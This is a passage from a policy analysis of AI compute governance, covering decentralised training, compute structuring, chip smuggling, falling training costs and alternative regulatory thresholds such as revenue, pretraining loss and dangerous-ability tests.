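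Decentralised training is closer to what critics of compute oversight fear, because the contributors can be individuals. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on several continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in three months. The largest decentralised runs by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models, but their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will catch up this decade.

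Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable to train a leading model on ordinary computers. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, however, the engineering problems are more manageable, and the main obstacle is the shortage of chips. The largest volunteer project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak, when it had 280,000 graphics processors, could in theory perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that the same machines would achieve less when training an AI model, because that work is very different from simulating proteins.

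If volunteers did train a model above a threshold, it might be unclear who had to report it. A government could put the duty on the organiser, as it does now with ordinary developers. If a network had no organiser, the government might turn to the contributors, some of whom would be people with a graphics card at home. As of mid-2025 no network had reached that point, although some start-ups were aiming for it. These projects recruit volunteers in public and publish their results, so evasion does not seem to be their purpose.

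### Who the small actors would be

Very few individuals could spend $200 million on a training run, let alone $850 million. The developers who could afford to split a run of that size are large companies, well-funded start-ups and governments, which are small only in comparison with the few companies that train leading models.

Most of them would also have little reason to do it. A company with thousands of staff would be risking its whole business to avoid duties that, under present law, are mostly reporting, testing and security. Splitting would probably cost more than complying. A government that had signed no treaty could build one large data centre. Compute structuring makes more sense for a company that the rules barred from training at all, or for a government that had promised to stop and wanted to cheat.

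A strict ban would therefore create far more evasion than a reporting duty. Banking is different because avoiding a report is so easy that even a customer with lawful money may be tempted to do it to escape the paperwork. To split his casino payment, Ratzlaf needed only a limousine ride and some cashier's cheques.

The compute lost by splitting work across sites also weakens the prediction that evaders would keep moving to smaller clusters each time the authority lowered its limit. If the limit fell from 16 chips to eight, a developer would need twice as many sites and would lose still more compute, whereas a depositor facing a lower threshold would just make more deposits. This difference may disappear if a dangerous model can eventually be trained with far less computation, because a few small clusters would then be enough.

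### Whom the countermeasures would watch

A government could still end up monitoring small users to catch a few large evaders. How many people this affected would depend on the method it chose.

Heim and Pilz suggest a government programme through which cloud providers would share data on their customers' use of chips and networks. The more parts a developer split a training run into, the smaller the customers the programme would need to cover. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, each of 400 equal parts would cost $175,000, or about $525,000 if splitting tripled the compute needed. Customers spending that much would include start-ups and university laboratories, but hardly any hobbyists.

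Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect structuring in practice. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, because work on customer checks and on monitoring how customers use chips has been slow, and they don't know how often anyone would attempt structuring. Detection by cloud providers also wouldn't cover someone who owned the chips.

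Requiring owners of smaller clusters to register would bring in many people with no connection to the evasion. With a limit of 16 chips, most of those added would be institutions and companies. With a limit of one or two, they would include consultants, small research groups and some enthusiasts. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that developers could arrange their hardware to escape rules aimed at large clusters, and recommends measures such as chip tracking, whistle-blowing and forensic accounting alongside limits on clusters.

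Purchase records could reveal a buyer who planned to spread 6,400 chips over 400 sites, because the manufacturer could count the chips as it sold them. The records would cover only buyers of AI chips, and at about $30,000 a chip, most buyers are organisations. Tracking second-hand chips would be harder unless dealers also had to identify their customers, a requirement similar to the $3,000 identity rule for money orders. Even then, a record of every AI chip sold would include far fewer private individuals than a record of every money order.

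Kryś and colleagues also suggest that export controls could focus more on the speed of a chip's memory and on the equipment that connects chips inside a server. Such rules would restrict products and might need no new records of users. But they could raise prices for honest customers or deny them useful hardware.

**Monitoring internet traffic.** Cloud providers could monitor the data passing in and out of their own large clusters, which would reveal something only about customers who rent many chips. Barnett considers having internet providers search for signs of split training. That would be much more intrusive, because internet providers carry everyone's traffic. Of these methods, only searching by internet providers is likely to put ordinary households under observation from the start.

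A government would have good reasons to try purchase records first, since they cover fewer people and a few manufacturers could supply most of them. Cash has no comparable record of sales to a small group of buyers, so authorities have to look for structuring in bank deposits, including those of ordinary people.

### The evasion that has already happened

Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced AI chips to China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s had reached China this way by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low end of that range is 45 times the 6,400 chips in the example.

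Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of missing or diverted chips, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, and assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of the total. It based that assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each probably sold. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and Epoch AI based its market calculation partly on that work.

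The alleged smugglers range from a college student with six chips to people who worked with Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers and other technology. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers for a government inspection after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors can still be deceived about chips, even though chips leave physical traces that cash does not.

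The largest cases account for most of the known volume. The Super Micro case and allegations about one Singaporean cloud company make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list:

**(141,000 + 111,000) ÷ 282,000 ≈ 89%**

Many of these allegations remain unproven, and the list may exaggerate the share of big operations because prosecutors and reporters have more reason to pursue them. Small dealers are active too. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips, and many sellers said they received dozens a month, though some of their customers wanted hundreds at a time. A courier with six chips may be a small actor, like someone a drug organisation pays to deposit its cash, but the demand comes mostly from companies.

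The American government has responded mainly by punishing companies and extending controls to more intermediaries. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling semiconductor technology to China. A single $252 million fine over chipmaking equipment accounted for more than half.

In November 2026 the department gave data centres that already served large Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. The threat of these penalties resembles FATF's pressure on governments more than a bank's checks on depositors.

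Smuggling could still bring controls to buyers inside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based there had bought advanced chips and leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). To stop this, officials might want sellers to check who owns their American customers too. An honest start-up could then have to name its shareholders to buy a server. Evasion would have widened the rule, as it widened bank reporting, but people buying laptops would not be affected.

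Smuggling and compute structuring can also reinforce each other. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may be missing from the sales and financial records that governments would use to find hidden clusters. A large stock of untracked chips would make purchase records less useful and give officials more reason to try intrusive methods.

### Running a released model

Someone who wants to use an advanced AI model doesn't have to train it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values that training produces, and anyone can download and run them. The largest of these models take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, just enough to load one. So a cluster that would take 400 years to perform 10^26 FLOP could run a model that someone else had trained with that much computation.

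A released model is much more like cash than a training run is. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, so it spreads even more easily than money. Thousands of people can hold it anonymously. Running it takes only a few chips, which they can rent, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. If a government decided that a released model was too dangerous to use, enforcing the ban would be much like trying to find every person with a bag of cash.

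Adapting a model can also take few resources. Developers often improve a finished model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Transformer, this requires less communication between chips than the original training, so it is easier to do on scattered machines. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines or clusters to adapt an existing model with 32 billion parameters into INTELLECT-2. Kryś and colleagues cite research suggesting that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than the model it started from, but they are unsure whether decentralised training was the reason.

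Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model does not give everyone its full power, because running it on a large scale takes specialised chips that most people can't afford. Someone who wanted thousands of copies to work together would need a large cluster, which the cloud provider could report, so monitoring large clusters is useful against that danger. But it is almost useless against a person who wants instructions for making a weapon, because they might need only one copy for an afternoon.

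Rules that count training compute would not detect either use, because neither involves much additional training. To detect them, a government would have to monitor what people ran, including on small rented machines. Barnett thinks it might become effectively impossible to stop people from using a dangerous model once it was public and small enough to run on unmonitored clusters.

A government could instead require the developer to test the model before releasing it, or forbid publication if it failed. Only companies able to train such models would have to comply, and nobody would need to inspect a customer's computations. But this protects privacy only while the model stays secret. If a thief copied it, or a developer in another country published something similar, the government would have to choose between accepting the risk and looking for users.

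## Whether falling training costs would force thresholds down

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper each year, so a small company, and perhaps an individual, may later be able to produce an ability that only the largest companies can produce today. If that ability is dangerous, a government may want to lower its compute threshold even if nobody has evaded the rules by splitting a training run or smuggling chips.

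### How fast training gets cheaper

Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). Part of the saving came from chips that perform more operations (FLOP) per dollar, and the rest came from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Only algorithmic progress changes how many FLOP a given ability takes.

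Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a given model falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the low end, a model that took 10^26 FLOP this year would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year. The threefold estimate comes from research by Ho and colleagues on 2012 to 2023. That research covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year.

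The highest figure comes from a forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. It compares models released between 2023 and 2025 to calculate how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's test scores fell. The compute needed fell 60-fold a year by one way of averaging the results and 16-fold by another. The post predicted a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between 2-fold and 200-fold.

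Critics replied that the method is unstable. At one level of ability the required compute fell only twofold a year, while at the next level down it fell almost 30,000-fold. Developers may also train newer models to do well on the tests. But the most persistent critic agreed that threefold was too low, and that critic's forecast for one model implied a 13-fold fall in a year.

The post measures catching up, which is easier than reaching a capability first because a follower knows the goal is possible and can train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation). But catching up is what matters for small actors, so the higher estimates deserve some weight here.

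Progress may have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Both more compute and better methods can reduce loss, so the faster fall does not translate directly into a yearly gain in efficiency.

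Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In early 2025 Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

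### How long a small cluster would take to catch up

Suppose an ability takes C FLOP to train today, a small actor can perform B FLOP, and better methods divide the requirement by g each year. After t years the ability takes C ÷ g^t. The small actor catches up when that equals B, which gives:

**t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Let C be 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, and B be 2.5 × 10^23, which 16 H100s can perform in a year. The requirement then has to fall 400-fold. With sixfold yearly progress:

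**t = ln(400) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 5.99 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 3.3 years**

| Yearly gain (g) | 16 H100s | $500,000 of the newest chips | One H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 years | 4.1 years | 8.0 years |
| 6 | 3.3 years | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 20 | 2.0 years | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

The third column assumes that the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that it did so for AI hardware between 2006 and 2021. The falling price makes little difference, because better methods reduce the amount of computation needed much faster than better chips reduce its price.

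These times are correct only if the yearly gain stays constant, the small actor knows the new methods, and 16 chips can train the model at all, which also depends on their memory. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and distillation requires access to a better model's answers. In policy proposals published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to create channels for developers to report attempts to copy their models through distillation.

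The calculation also assumes that savings found on large training runs carry over to small ones, which is uncertain. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of better ways to divide work among many chips, which developers can test only if they have many chips. Such an improvement could save a company with 10,000 chips a lot of computation and do nothing for someone with 16. If methods that cut the computation for a large run sixfold only halved it for a small one, the wait would be 8.6 years instead of 3.3.

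Kaplan's figures suggest a shorter wait, because C, the compute an ability takes today, may be smaller than outsiders thought. If an ability took 10^25 FLOP today and training efficiency improved sixfold a year, 16 H100s would be enough to produce it about two years from now. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called the news bad for international agreements that depend on counting compute. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously.

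Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models but not all, and Nesov guessed that the strongest took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, 10^26 remains a reasonable starting point for the formula.

### Why the largest developers may stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given standard. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Both happen at once, so a small developer who reaches today's standard may still be far behind those who spend more.

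With sixfold progress a year, it would take 3.3 years before 16 H100s could train a model as good as today's leading ones. By then, a company that still used 10^26 FLOP would have a model that would take 4 × 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods. The company would still be using 400 times as much compute as the 16 H100s, and the gap would grow if it bought more chips.

New abilities, including dangerous ones, would therefore generally appear first at the companies that a high threshold already covers. Heim and Pilz conclude that if the worst dangers come from the most capable models of the day, oversight of large developers could address them "at least for a time".

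The performance effect is weaker where better models stop being more useful. Programs were already reading handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements gave the leaders little advantage while everyone else caught up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Most AI applications seem to be far from their ceiling, but a dangerous ability could have one too. If a model already gives correct instructions for making a weapon, a better model may add little.

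The model also assumes that every developer has equal access to better methods. Secrecy increases the leaders' advantage. But if recent progress comes mainly from better methods, as Kaplan reports, part of that advantage could disappear when someone publishes or steals them, because competitors can copy methods but not data centres.

### When an old ability is still dangerous

The access effect matters most for an ability that remains dangerous long after the leading models have surpassed it. Heim and Pilz call the time between a large developer's discovery of an ability and its spread to many others the critical period. Suppose that in January 2027 a company finds that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Under the formula, someone with 16 H100s could reproduce the model in the spring of 2030 if progress is sixfold a year, or in the middle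 of 2028 if it is 60-fold.

Whether that is long enough depends on the defence. In computer security, the company could use its better model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. It could also run many more copies of its model than an attacker could. Biology is harder, because a very capable model might still not find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model had designed. Defences such as disease surveillance and medical stockpiles take years to build, as Anthropic notes in its proposals, so the critical period could end before they were ready.

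If the defences were not ready, officials might try to make the threshold follow the ability down. This would bring individuals under the rule surprisingly soon. Training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's price. With sixfold progress and chips that double in value for money every two years, the cost of the same ability would fall about 8.5-fold a year:

**ln($70 million ÷ $10,000) ÷ ln(8.5) ≈ 4.1 years**

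After about six years of threefold progress a year, or two years of 60-fold progress, the threshold would apply to anyone who spent $10,000 on training, including many people whose models were harmless. This calculation, too, assumes that the savings carry over to small training runs.

Heim and Pilz accept some of this pressure, although Heim also helped design the know-your-customer scheme for large customers. They want governments to prepare early for abilities that are inherently hard to defend against, partly by developing tighter controls on access to compute. They would use these controls only if necessary to delay the spread of such abilities.

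Barnett argues that governments would have to lower the threshold in the treaty he analyses if developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model below it, because a ban that permits such a model has failed. Officials have more freedom to leave a reporting threshold alone, because a reporting duty can still be useful even if it misses some dangerous models.

Strict limits on compute might also slow the fall in training costs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* argues that restricting compute could slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to develop and test new methods. A reporting requirement would not have this effect, because it would not restrict anyone's use of chips.

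### What happens if legislators do nothing

Inflation widened American bank reporting because the $10,000 threshold was worth less each year. A threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP is different because two trends affect it in opposite ways.

Cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more training runs above the compute threshold, much as inflation brings more transactions above the bank threshold. Inflation took about 18 years to halve the real value of the bank threshold, while the price of a given number of FLOP has tended to halve every two years. Even at that rate, the cost of 10^25 FLOP would take about 19 years to fall from $7 million to the bank threshold of $10,000.

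As algorithms improve, more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer who stays just below 10^26 FLOP in 2028 could train a model that would have taken about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2026 methods. That developer would not have to report under a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP, while a less efficient company with a worse model might have to.

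If legislators leave a FLOP threshold unchanged, it will cover more companies each year but miss more and more capable models. It probably won't cover ordinary individuals for a decade or more. In banking, leaving the threshold unchanged was enough to cover more and more ordinary transactions. Covering small developers on a similar scale would probably require a decision to lower the compute threshold, which opponents could see and fight. They would have less opportunity to do so if the law let an agency change the threshold by itself.

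Pressure for such a decision already exists. Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California's law but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because they relied on that threshold.

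A leading developer proposed this tenfold cut because of efficiency rather than evasion. The proposal supports the prediction that thresholds will come under pressure to fall. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made the opposite complaint in October, writing that a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November he argued that 10^25 was about a hundredth of what leading models use and that small companies would find compliance harder to afford, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's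 figures, published four days later, suggest that the gap is much smaller for many of Anthropic's models. But Sacks has a point that the law would cover more companies over time if the threshold stays fixed and the law sets no other condition.

### Thresholds based on something other than FLOP

Legislators can avoid part of this problem by adding a test of company size. Anthropic's proposed duties would apply only to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would be adjusted for inflation, which the Treasury has never done with the $10,000 bank threshold. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

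Under these tests, the compute threshold could fall a long way without covering a hobbyist or a university. But the tests could also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt even if it used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model. A large company might also try to train its models through a small subsidiary, so the law would have to count related companies together.

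American bills already often combine a high FLOP threshold with one for revenue or the cost of compute, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A threshold based on the cost of training would not cover more people merely because chips got cheaper. If $70 million buys 10^26 FLOP today, it will buy twice as much in two years, and a developer could use all of it without exceeding a $70 million threshold. But such a threshold would start to miss capable models even sooner than a fixed FLOP threshold would, and unless the law adjusted it, inflation would slowly lower it in real terms.

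Another possibility is to measure the model instead of the resources used to train it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought this much better than counting compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. (METR evaluates AI models and also published the analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham.) Legislators could use the same measure to decide who must report.

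Loss also leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against 149. A developer under a limit on loss could therefore put more effort into later training, which Kaplan warns might create new safety problems.

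Developers could also manipulate the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so gets the worst possible score on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, but they warn that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using in full. Abilities could then improve very quickly if the limit ended or someone stole the methods.

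The most direct test would measure a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on these abilities may make sense if dangerous models come to need less compute. Kaplan proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they help develop their successors. These tests would not become more lenient as training got more efficient.

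| Basis of the threshold | If nobody changes it as training gets cheaper | Who could come under it |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | More runs exceed it, but better models stay below | At first companies, eventually individuals |
| Cost of training | Better models stay below, while inflation slowly lowers it | Developers with large budgets |
| Company revenue or research spending | Dangerous models from small developers are exempt | Large companies |
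| Pretraining loss | It covers good text predictors, however cheap | Eventually small developers |
| Dangerous abilities | It covers dangerous models, however cheap | Eventually anyone able to train one |

Thresholds based on a model's abilities are better at finding dangerous models, but they give small developers less protection from a widening of the rules. Someone has to test a model to know whether it exceeds the threshold. If only large companies had to run the tests, a dangerous model from a small developer could go unnoticed. If everyone had to, a student who trained a model on a rented chip would need to show that it was safe. A legislator could require routine tests only from large companies and let officials designate a smaller model when they had evidence that it was dangerous, as the European Commission already can.
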